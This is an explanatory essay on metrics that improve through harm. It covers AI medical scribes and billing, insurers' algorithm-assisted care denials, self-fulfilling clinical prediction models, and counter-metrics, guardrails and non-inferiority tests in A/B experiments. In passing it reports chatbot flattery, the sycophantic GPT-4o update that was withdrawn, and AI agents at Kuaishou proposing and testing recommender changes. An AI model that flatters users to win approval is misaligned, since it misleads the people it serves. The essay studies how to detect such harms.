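Counting diagnoses has its own weakness, because the count depends on what doctors write down, and software now does some of that writing. AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Doctors like these tools because they can spend less of the evening typing. But the note also helps determine what the doctor's employer can charge.

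US doctors bill most follow-up visits at one of five levels, based on the visit's complexity or length. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, pays very roughly $90 for a level-three visit and $130 for a level-four visit. Suppose a clinic has 500 visits at each of these two levels. If fuller notes move 100 visits from level three to level four, revenue rises from $110,000 to $114,000, although the patients and their treatment are the same.

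Recorded diagnoses can bring in money too. More than half of people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member. The government pays more for members with more serious diagnoses on record.

In a 2025 policy brief, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky warned that AI scribes could set off an arms race over billing codes. One of their examples was Riverside Health, a Virginia health system. After adopting a scribe, it billed for 11% more physician work and recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments.

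Hospitals can reply that the old notes were wrong. A tired doctor who treats four problems and writes down two undercharges and leaves the next doctor with an incomplete record. Insurers tend to see the higher bills as overcharging, and some have responded by cutting payments. In 2025 Cigna announced that it would pay for some level-four and level-five visits at one level lower.

A figure like Riverside's can't settle the dispute, because billed work might rise when doctors see more patients, when they record the same work more fully, or when the software makes a routine visit sound complicated. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the notes with recordings of the visits and check whether anyone treated the newly recorded conditions. A diagnosis of early kidney disease is useful if it leads a doctor to change a prescription, but if it appears only on the bill, it costs taxpayers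 money and leaves the patient with a misleading record. So far the evidence is mostly about revenue, with little on whether patients are better or worse off.

### Denials at Medicare Advantage insurers

A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. One of its main tools for spending less is prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. Refusing a useless treatment saves money without harming anyone, but refusing a necessary one looks identical in the accounts.

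The most detailed evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They concentrated on post-acute care, which patients need after leaving hospital, often following a fall or a stroke. In 2023 an average post-acute stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility, which offers more intensive therapy, and $43,000 in a long-term hospital for the most seriously ill, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

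| UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | – | – | 7.6% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 post-acute denials in 2019 and 75,000 in 2022. Yet UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate, the figure the public can see, hardly moved, because post-acute care is a small part of all requests. If post-acute care made up 2% of requests, for example, a 14-percentage-point rise in its denial rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate.

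At CVS even the post-acute denial rate was fairly stable, but the company put 57.5% more requests through the process in 2022 than in 2019, while its membership grew by about 40%. Based on the subcommittee's figures, CVS's denial rate for the three kinds of facility rose only from about 24% to 26%, but the number of denials rose from roughly 36,000 to 61,000.

The case against Humana is weaker. The subcommittee emphasised that Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such care. But Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic. The rate was 57.3% in 2019 and 61.4% in 2022, so most of the rise was a return to the earlier level. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019, but *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*,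 from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reports that it had more than doubled from the 2022 figure to 13.5% by June 2024.

### What the insurers' software did

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. According to minutes of a committee meeting, reviewers worked faster with the model and also denied more requests. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be correct, since a tool that finds relevant facts in a long medical file should change some decisions. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. A careful test would also have checked whether reviewers using the model overlooked evidence in the patient's favour, but the subcommittee does not describe such a check.

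CVS tested its own approval model in 2019, counting as a "mistake" any approval of a request that its staff thought they should deny. With the model set to maximise savings, the mistake rate was 1.5% and CVS netted about $3.6 million. With the model set to maximise automatic approvals, the rate was 2.1% and CVS lost more than $400,000. For post-acute admissions, the mistake rate was 5.2%, ten times the rate for ordinary hospital admissions, and CVS planned to approve far fewer of them automatically.

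This model could not wrongly deny anyone, because it sent every case it didn't approve to a human. But CVS tested it on the assumption that the staff's denials were correct. If a reviewer had wrongly refused a stroke patient and the model approved her, CVS would have counted the approval as an error. The same problem arises when a lender tests a credit model by how often it agrees with loan officers. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

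In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving hospital and other inpatient admissions could save at most $13.3 million in staff costs across the company, whereas denying such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Earlier that year, it had shelved a plan to require prior authorisation less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

All three insurers replied that their software could only approve requests and that humans made every final denial. The subcommittee accepted that this might be technically true, but thought reviewers could feel pressure to follow the software. It did not establish how many denials the software caused. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose while the company was introducing several tools and moving the management of post-acute care to naviHealth, a sister company, so the timing doesn't show whether the increase came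 from an algorithm or from stricter managers.

Lower use of these facilities doesn't prove that patients did worse. Some studies, mostly on data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and recovered at least as well. Government inspectors who reviewed a sample of 2019 denials concluded that 13% of the requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules. That error rate is serious for a patient such as an 85-year-old with a broken hip, but most of the denials in the sample were within the rules.

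### What appeals reveal

People who have just left hospital are badly placed to fight an insurance company, and many don't appeal when it denies them coverage. The number of appeals, which an insurer might reasonably use to judge its denials, can therefore stay low even when the denials are wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. NaviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, a higher rate than insurers that handled requests themselves, and 97% of its appealed denials were overturned.

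Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied about 120. Patients appealed 22 of these denials and won 21 of the appeals, and the other 99 denials stood. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 95% of all denials were mistakes. The share could be anywhere from about 17% (0.18 × 0.95), if only the successful appeals had good cases, to about 99%, if everyone who didn't appeal had one too. Narrowing that range would require reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

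Even the 17% may be too high, because an insurer might give in on appeal when it thinks its denial was right. KFF points out that an insurer that rejects an appeal must send it to an independent reviewer, and that losing there can hurt the insurer's official quality rating. But insurers don't give in to everyone, since they reversed only 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term hospitals. The simplest explanation of the 95% is that the first reviews of nursing-facility requests were often poor. Patients who win on appeal still lose time, since an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average.

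UnitedHealthcare had noticed its own high rate of reversals. In December 2022, staff met to discuss using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal, with the stated aim of making the right decision earlier. Using the predictions to find weak denials in general would be an improvement, but if the company corrected only the denials likely to be appealed, appeals and reversals would both fall while patients who didn't appeal kept losing care. The subcommittee's documents show only that staff discussed the idea.

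### The lawsuits in 2026

Families of UnitedHealthcare members sued the company in 2023 over nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm for estimating how long a patient needs to stay in a facility. Potter (2026), a critic of the health insurance industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

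The popular claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. As with the inspector general's figures, the success rate among patients who appealed isn't the error rate for all patients, and here it is even weaker evidence about the rest because so few appealed.

The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue breach of contract, because UnitedHealthcare's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on the algorithm's goals, its expected savings and how naviHealth evaluated its staff, but did not require it to produce the source code (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). UnitedHealthcare had objected that some of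 the requests for information rested on a "faulty premise", because it denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

No court has yet ruled on who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the target for the case to be ready for trial. A similar case against Humana is also at an early stage. In August 2025 a judge allowed claims including fraud and breach of contract to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The two sides were still negotiating the timetable in July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

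### Accuracy that rises because patients are harmed

According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. If most patients leave when coverage ends, such a target would make the algorithm look accurate whether or not it was. In one case before the Senate subcommittee, the algorithm projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth ended coverage on day 17.

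*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this problem mathematically. It considers a model that predicts an outcome, such as surviving six months, and a hospital that treats only patients whose predicted chance is above a cutoff. Hospitals sometimes reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook when the treatment is scarce or has severe side effects.

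They measure accuracy by the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which lenders also use to test credit models. Here it is the probability that a random survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Their two main definitions are:

- A model and its cutoff are self-fulfilling if the AUC after the hospital starts using them is at least as high as it was before.
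- A model is harmful to a group of patients if the group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

An invented example shows how an accurate model can lead to harm. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. Six-month survival is 70% in the first group and 50% in the second, and the model predicts these rates exactly. The hospital then stops treating the second group because of its poorer outlook, and survival in that group falls to 30%.

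| | Everyone treated | Second group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in first group | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors in second group | 50 | 30 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Pairs of one survivor and one death | 120 × 80 = 9,600 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| Pairs the model ranks correctly | 70 × 50 = 3,500 | 70 × 70 = 4,900 |
| Tied pairs | 4,600 | 4,200 |
| AUC | (3,500 + 2,300) ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.60 | (4,900 + 2,100) ÷ 10,000 = 0.70 |

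Twenty more people die, and the model's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model had already ranked the second group lower, so making that group worse off widens the gap between the groups and makes the ranking more reliable. For two equal groups with survival rates *a* and *b*, where the model ranks the first group higher:

AUC = ½ + (*a* − *b*) ÷ [2(*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*)]

In their main theorem, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a sizeable class of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. They assume two groups of patients, an old policy that treated either everyone or no one, a new policy that treats only one group, and the same mix of patients before and after the change. They also show that a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and that a model does harm exactly when it takes treatment away from a group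 that benefits from it or gives it to a group that treatment hurts.

Suppose a treatment helps everybody and everybody has been getting it. Using any survival model to withdraw the treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook will then harm those patients, while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. This is true however accurate the model was on past data, so a better validation study before launch would not prevent the harm.

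The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who gain least and withholds radiotherapy from those who would have gained most.

### When a helpful model seems to get worse

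The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two groups of 100 people, none of whom takes a preventive drug. The risk is 10% in one group and 30% in the other, which gives an AUC of about 0.66. Using the model's predictions, doctors give the drug to the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 15%. Heart attacks drop from 40 to 25, and the AUC drops to about 0.56. If the drug had reduced the risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.50, and the model would appear worthless because the treatment it prompted had removed the difference in risk between the groups.

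A change in AUC therefore means nothing until one knows what the model predicts and how the hospital treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

| Outcome the model predicts | Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
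| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A rise means harm in two of the four rows and benefit in the other two. In principle, a hospital would know which row it was in and could use the table to interpret its own figures. But the old policy rarely matches a row exactly, because doctors have usually treated some patients in each group. Doctors also don't always follow the model, and the mix of patients changes from year to year.

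The theorem also doesn't show how often this kind of harm occurs in hospitals. In simulations with ordinary-sized treatment effects, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. The radiotherapy case is also hypothetical. But the worry is older than AI and arose from the care of real patients. In 2001 Becker and colleagues argued in *Neurology* that doctors were withdrawing life support from patients with brain haemorrhages whom they expected to do badly, and that the resulting deaths made the predictions look better than they were.

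Standard monitoring would get both of the invented examples wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a finding that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after launch. They propose a formal test, which raises an alarm if

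accuracy before launch − accuracy now > τ

where τ is the largest drop the hospital is willing to accept. This is a sensible way to catch a model that has gone out of date. With τ set at 0.05, it would raise an alarm about the heart attack model, whose AUC fell by 0.10 as it prevented 15 heart attacks. For the model that cost 20 lives the left-hand side is −0.10, and no positive value of τ would trigger an alarm.

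A calibration check would do better in the survival example. A model is well calibrated when its predicted percentages match what happens, so that about half of the patients with a predicted 50% chance survive. The model predicted 50% survival for the second group but only 30% lived, which should make someone ask what had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed any outcomes, so it was no use for deciding treatment. Hospitals should therefore expect a useful model's calibration to slip, and check whether patients do better or worse than it predicted.

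The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the survival example, the retrained model would predict a 30% chance for the second group. Its predictions would exactly match the results as long as the hospital kept withholding the treatment.

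## Counter-metrics: measures that must not worsen when the main one improves

A hospital that judged its survival model by AUC alone would have seen the change that caused 20 deaths as an improvement. It would have noticed the harm if it had also tracked survival among the patients it stopped treating. Survival would then have been a counter-metric, a measure that an organisation tracks alongside a success metric because it should worsen if the success comes from harm.

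Managers used the idea long before online experiments. In his 1983 book *High Output Management*, Andrew Grove, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, advised readers to pair indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured" (quoted in *Leadership Library*). Grove wrote that managers, like cyclists, tend to steer towards whatever they are looking at. A manager who watches inventory will reduce it. This saves money until demand rises and the company runs short, so the manager should watch shortages too. Holistics' *Beware What You Measure* gives the example of pairing the number of deals a sales team closes with customer retention. Salespeople can close more deals by overpromising, but the customers they misled will probably leave.

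Companies that run A/B tests often set a limit on how far the counter-metric may worsen. A counter-metric with such a limit is called a guardrail metric, and a change that breaches the limit should not be released.

### Choosing a counter-metric

Choosing counter-metrics works better when a company starts with the possible harms rather than the data it already has. For example, suppose a company judges its help-page chatbot by containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human.

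1. List the ways the success metric could rise through harm. The company could hide the "speak to a person" button, or the bot could wear customers out with repeated questions.
2. For each one, find a measure that would move the other way. Repeat contacts would catch customers who try again but not those who give up for good. A survey of a random sample of customers a week later, asking whether they solved the problem, would catch both.
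3. Check who can influence that measure. If the chatbot team runs the survey, it can send it only after conversations that ended with a thank-you. Another department should choose the sample.

Applied to the systems in earlier sections, the same steps give pairs like these:

| System | Success metric | How harm could improve it | Counter-metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Queries or revenue per user | Bad results force people to search again | Sessions per user |
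| Feed | Time spent | People stay up later than they want to | Share of surveyed users who say they stayed longer than they meant to |
| General chatbot | Thumbs-up rate | The model flatters people | Share of test questions on which it corrects a mistaken user |
| Lender | Default rate | The lender refuses people who would have repaid | Approval rate, overall and by group |
| Health insurer | Spending per member | The insurer refuses necessary care | Share of a random sample of denials that independent doctors would reverse |
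| Hospital risk model | AUC | Doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a poor outlook | Survival among those patients, compared with before |

A good counter-metric for one product can be a bad one for another. Return visits, for example, work for a search engine but not for a chatbot that can increase them by flattering users.

A pair of metrics can work even when each is easy to manipulate, as long as manipulating one worsens the other. A lender can raise its approval rate simply by approving more people, but if those people can't repay, the default rate will rise. At the online lender Affirm, the fraud team was responsible for both fraud and false positives, the honest transactions it rejected, according to Sacra's *Trisha Kothari, CEO of Unit21, on the fraud problem in fintech*. Kothari points out that rejecting every transaction would eliminate fraud but also end the business. False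 positives are hard to count, though, because of selective labels.

### Why "no significant decline" is not evidence of safety

Suppose a search engine tests a change that raises revenue, but sessions per user appear to fall by 0.4%. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 0.3%. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about −1.0% to +0.2%. It includes zero, so the decline is not statistically significant, and many companies would release the change.

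With nine times as many users, the standard error would be 0.1%. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would run from −0.6% to −0.2%, and the company would block the change. So a team that wants to release something has a reason to run a small test, because the same estimated harm passes in a small test and fails in a large one.

Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Neutral Is Not Free* that most experimentation platforms still apply this rule to "neutral launches", changes such as code migrations that should not affect the metrics. They point out that the rule can also be too strict, because a very large test can detect a trivial decline and block the launch.

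A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the company fixes a margin, the largest decline it would accept. It then assumes that the change does at least that much damage, and releases it only if the data are strong enough to reject the assumption. The method comes from drug trials. In FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the hypothesis to reject is C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one and M is the margin. For a metric that should be high, the change passes if

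(estimate + margin) ÷ standard error > critical value

A critical value of 1.96 gives a change whose true decline equals the margin a 2.5% chance of passing. Here is an invented example with a margin of 0.5% and an estimated decline of 0.2%:

| Standard error | Test statistic | 95% confidence interval | Non-inferiority test | "No significant decline" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | (−0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 3.0 | −0.40% to −0.004% | Pass | Block |
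| 0.3% | (−0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 0.3 = 1.0 | −0.79% to +0.39% | Not settled | Pass |

The two rules disagree in both rows. With the larger standard error, the team has neither shown that the change is harmful nor ruled out an unacceptable decline, so it needs data from more users.

The change that passes is probably slightly harmful, since its whole confidence interval is below zero. It still passes because the company decided in advance to accept a decline of up to 0.5%. The FDA guidance includes a similar case, in which a new drug is significantly worse than the old one but still meets the standard. A manager who takes "non-inferior" to mean "harmless" will therefore be misled.

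### Setting the margin

An impatient team will want a generous margin for how much a counter-metric may worsen. The European Medicines Agency faces the same problem with drug companies. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires companies to fix the margin beforehand. When the aim is to show that a new drug is nearly as good as an old one, they must justify the margin by how much loss would be clinically acceptable. They should not choose a margin because an affordable trial could meet it. They also may not widen it because they expect the drug to have other advantages, such as fewer side effects, unless they have already demonstrated those advantages.

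Technology companies could reasonably adopt all of this, but the tests would need many users. With a margin of 0.5%, a team needs a standard error of about 0.18% to have an 80% chance of passing a change that truly has no effect. Halving the margin would require four times as many users. Alcain and colleagues say that practitioners often give up on non-inferiority tests for this reason and go back to testing for a significant decline.

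Poor measurement also makes the test easier to pass. If hardly anyone can find the complaint form, the two groups will file about the same number of complaints however bad the new version is. The draft guideline calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity", and warns that a trial without it makes treatments look more alike than they are. Poor measurement usually makes it harder to show that a drug is better, but in a trial meant to show that a drug is no worse, it can help a worse drug pass.

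A company can check a counter-metric by running it on a change it already knows was harmful. OpenAI, for example, could run any new sycophancy test on the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. If that model passes, the test is no use as a guardrail.

### Spotify's decision rule

Most experiments have several guardrails, and a change has to pass all of them. Suppose there are five, each with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. If they are independent, a harmless change passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With ten guardrails, it passes 11% of the time. Engineers will soon want fewer guardrails if two-thirds of their harmless changes are blocked.

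Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify deals with this. Its rule recommends releasing a change only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
- no success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse;
- no check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that the two groups are the sizes that random assignment should produce.

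In one example, a team tries to increase the minutes people spend listening to music. It uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case people merely switch from podcasts to music, and also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

Statisticians normally demand stronger evidence when an experiment has many metrics, because one of them may improve by luck. Spotify does this for success metrics, since any one of them is enough. It doesn't do it for guardrails, because a harmful change would have to get past every one. Guardrails instead multiply the chances of blocking a good change, so Spotify raises the power of each test. If β is the acceptable chance of missing a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each test needs power of

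1 − β ÷ (G + 1)

With β at 20% and five guardrails, this comes to 96.7% power per test. Each of the six tests (five guardrails and one for success) then has a 3.3% chance of failing a good change, so the chance that at least one does can't exceed 20%, whether or not the metrics are related. The third and fourth conditions require a further, usually small, adjustment. At the usual 2.5% error rate, each guardrail test needs about 83% more users than it would at 80% power.

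The slightly harmful change in the table above could pass the third condition. Its decline is 2.0 standard errors, which would be significant in a single test, but Spotify divides the permitted error rate among all its tests for deterioration and quality. If 14 tests share 5%, as in one of Schultzberg and colleagues' simulations, a decline has to reach roughly 2.7 standard errors to be significant.

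Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account for engineers, says the company built the first version in early 2020 after studying how its staff used metrics. It also says the rule won't suit every decision. Even so, a written rule makes it harder for a team to look at the results first and then decide which metrics mattered.

### Airbnb's guardrails

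Airbnb wanted to stop teams from improving their own numbers at other teams' expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system with three checks:

- Impact: the estimated decline in a metric must be smaller than a threshold *t*.
- Power: the standard error must be below a fraction of *t*, such as 0.8 × *t*, so that a team can't pass by running a tiny test.
- Significant decline: for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant decline counts, however small.

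If a change fails a check, the affected teams review it. Smaller experiments can have a higher *t* so that they finish in about the same time as larger ones.

This is more lenient than a non-inferiority test. With *t* at 0.5%, an estimated decline of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.3% passes both the impact and power checks, but the non-inferiority test is inconclusive. A change whose true decline is exactly 0.5% has an even chance of passing the impact check. In return, Airbnb can run much smaller experiments. It allows a standard error of up to 0.4%, while a non-inferiority test needs 0.18%, which would take about five times as many users.

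Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review. The other 20 may have been false alarms, or the teams may have decided the harm was worth it. The published figures don't show which, and that information is needed to judge whether the guardrails work.

### Small losses that add up

A margin limits the damage from one release, but a large company makes hundreds. If 20 releases each reduce sessions per user by 0.2%, all of them could pass with a margin of 0.5%, but the total loss would be about 4% (1 − 0.998²⁰).

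Statisticians call this "bio-creep" in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The margin for each was five percentage points. Every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points from the current version and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Two such updates reduce both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 of them would lower each by 12.5 points without any single update breaching the margin.

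When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions limited the decline. Comparing only with the original version isn't enough, because a company that has improved its software can later lose the improvement and still win approval. This policy did worst in a simulation where the software first improved and then fluctuated.

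The stricter policies also slow down good updates. When the simulated company kept offering large improvements, its software ended up about four points less accurate under one of these policies than under the policy based only on the latest version. That loss may be acceptable in medicine. Feng and colleagues still doubt that an automatic rule can work indefinitely, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

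A medical company can run its old software on stored scans, but a feed company has to keep some people on the old version to get evidence from it. A simpler partial remedy is an annual budget for losses. If the company will accept a 1% loss in sessions over a year, each release uses up part of that 1%, and a team that wants the last 0.2% has to argue that its release should get it over other teams' releases.

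Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful change will pass. A change whose true decline equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but if a team tests ten versions with only cosmetic differences, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse. Repeated attempts have also become easier. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, AI agents now propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the A/B tests. *AgentX* (2026) reports that three of these agents turned 374 ideas into 10 releasable changes in three weeks.

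### Averages that hide a badly harmed minority

An average decline of 0.2% could mean that everybody is 0.2% worse off, or that 2% of people are 10% worse off and nobody else is affected. A guardrail on the average can't distinguish the two, and with a margin of 0.5% it would allow both.

The obvious remedy is to test each group separately, as Feng and colleagues suggest when they discuss guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. If the standard error for all users is 0.1%, it will be about 0.7% for a group that makes up 2% of them, since the group has a fiftieth of the data. The test would easily detect a 10% decline in that group. But even a harmless change would usually fail a test with the original 0.5% margin, so the company would have to run a far larger experiment or accept a wider margin of perhaps 2%, which means tolerating more harm to the minority than to everyone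 else.

The company also has to know who is in the group. A lender can compare approval rates by age or neighbourhood, but a chatbot company has no list of users who are close to a mental health crisis. Counting severe events would probably protect these users better than breaking down an average by group. For example, the company could track how many conversations per million contain signs of delusion and set a limit on that number.

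### When the counter-metric becomes a target

Once staff know that a counter-metric can block their work, they have a reason to improve it directly. For example, an insurer could lower its reversal rate by correcting only the denials it expects patients to appeal.

It helps to make another team responsible for the counter-metric. At Airbnb, a metric that blocks one team's change is often one that another team is judged by, so that team has its own reason to object. This arrangement doesn't help when nobody in the company is responsible for the people being harmed, such as rejected loan applicants. Random samples are also harder to manipulate than fixed ones. An insurer that doesn't know which denials outside doctors will review has to improve all of them.

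### Vetoes, weighted scores and limits agreed beforehand

Sooner or later a success metric rises while a counter-metric falls, and somebody has to decide. With a veto, any breach blocks the change. With a weighted score, the company adds up the gains and losses and releases the change if the total is positive. In this invented example the estimates are precise, and the company counts a 1% loss of sessions as heavily as a 10% gain in revenue:

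| Change | Revenue per user | Sessions per user | Weighted score | Veto at a 0.5% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken ranking | +30% | −2% | 30 − 20 = +10: release | Block |
| Small redesign | +1% | −0.2% | 1 − 2 = −1: block | Release |

The broken search engine passes under the weighted score because its revenue gain is so large. Increasing the weight on sessions to 20 would block it, but a change with a still larger revenue gain would pass. This is a serious weakness when the harm itself produces the gain, because more harm can then raise the score enough for the change to be released.

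A veto can also block a worthwhile change, such as one that halves the number of crashes but reduces podcast listening by 0.6%. With a weighted score, a company at least has to state how much it values each metric relative to the others. Schultzberg and colleagues object that setting the weights takes long research and a lot of internal consensus, and that staff can find the resulting score hard to understand.

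Alcain and colleagues suggest using both policies, letting the single worst result decide for non-negotiable metrics such as server errors and a weighted sum decide for the rest. They would apply either policy to the expected loss, which is the probability that a change is harmful multiplied by the average size of the harm when it is. In the earlier example, the estimated decline of 0.2% gives an expected loss of 0.20% if the standard error is 0.1%, and 0.25% if it is 0.3%. Greater uncertainty raises the expected loss, so a team gains nothing by running a small test.

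The evidence for this method is thin. Alcain and colleagues tried it on 17 past experiments where an expert committee had released 14 changes and blocked three. Blocking any change with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 17 decisions, but so did a simpler rule based only on the probability of harm. Matching the committee's decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were right.

Kuaishou's agents use a weighted score based on "lifetime value". One moderately bad result doesn't automatically stop a change, although severe deterioration does. Changes that trigger a guardrail go to human reviewers, and *AgentX* explains that a change with a moderate breach can still go ahead through an exception process if its benefit is large enough. This is sensible for ordinary trade-offs and avoids rejecting good changes because of noise. But such a score counts harm to users only as far as it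 reduces their value to the company, and the exception process favours the changes with the largest gains, some of which may be large because the changes are harmful.

A limit on a counter-metric won't hold if managers can ignore it without consequences. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but managers went by the A/B results, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much doubt would be enough to stop a release. A limit is easier to defend if it is set before the test, when nobody yet knows how much money it will cost. The company should also decide in advance who may waive the limit, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the main metric, and require that person to give written reasons and set a date for checking what happened. It could also demand better evidence for a waiver as the gain gets larger, whereas companies usually demand less.

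## Alarms that treat an unexpected gain as something to investigate

Counter-metrics only work if somebody anticipates how a change might do harm. A harm that nobody foresaw may still show up as an unexpected rise in the success metric, and an operator can set an alarm for that. The alarm doesn't distinguish harms from improvements, so it is useful only as a prompt to investigate.

### Why most alerts only watch for declines

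Most alerts fire only when a metric gets worse. An online shop's engineers will want a warning if sales fall 10% below forecast, and the hospital accuracy test proposed by Dolin and colleagues fires only when accuracy drops. This makes sense for outages, which cost money by the minute. A rise in sales seems less urgent, and someone may take credit for it before anyone investigates.

Someone also has to deal with each alert. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the detecting of problems, while people still do a lot of the investigating and responding. A team that already gets too many warnings about problems will be reluctant to add warnings about unexpected gains.

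### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have used two-sided alarms for a century. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the control chart in the 1920s. An inspector plots a measurement each day and investigates any that is more than three standard deviations above or below the usual level. An unusually low number of defects might mean that the factory has improved, or that someone has stopped checking properly.

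If the daily figures are independent and follow a normal distribution, a control chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. But it is slow to detect moderate changes. A lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about 44 days on average to trigger an alarm.

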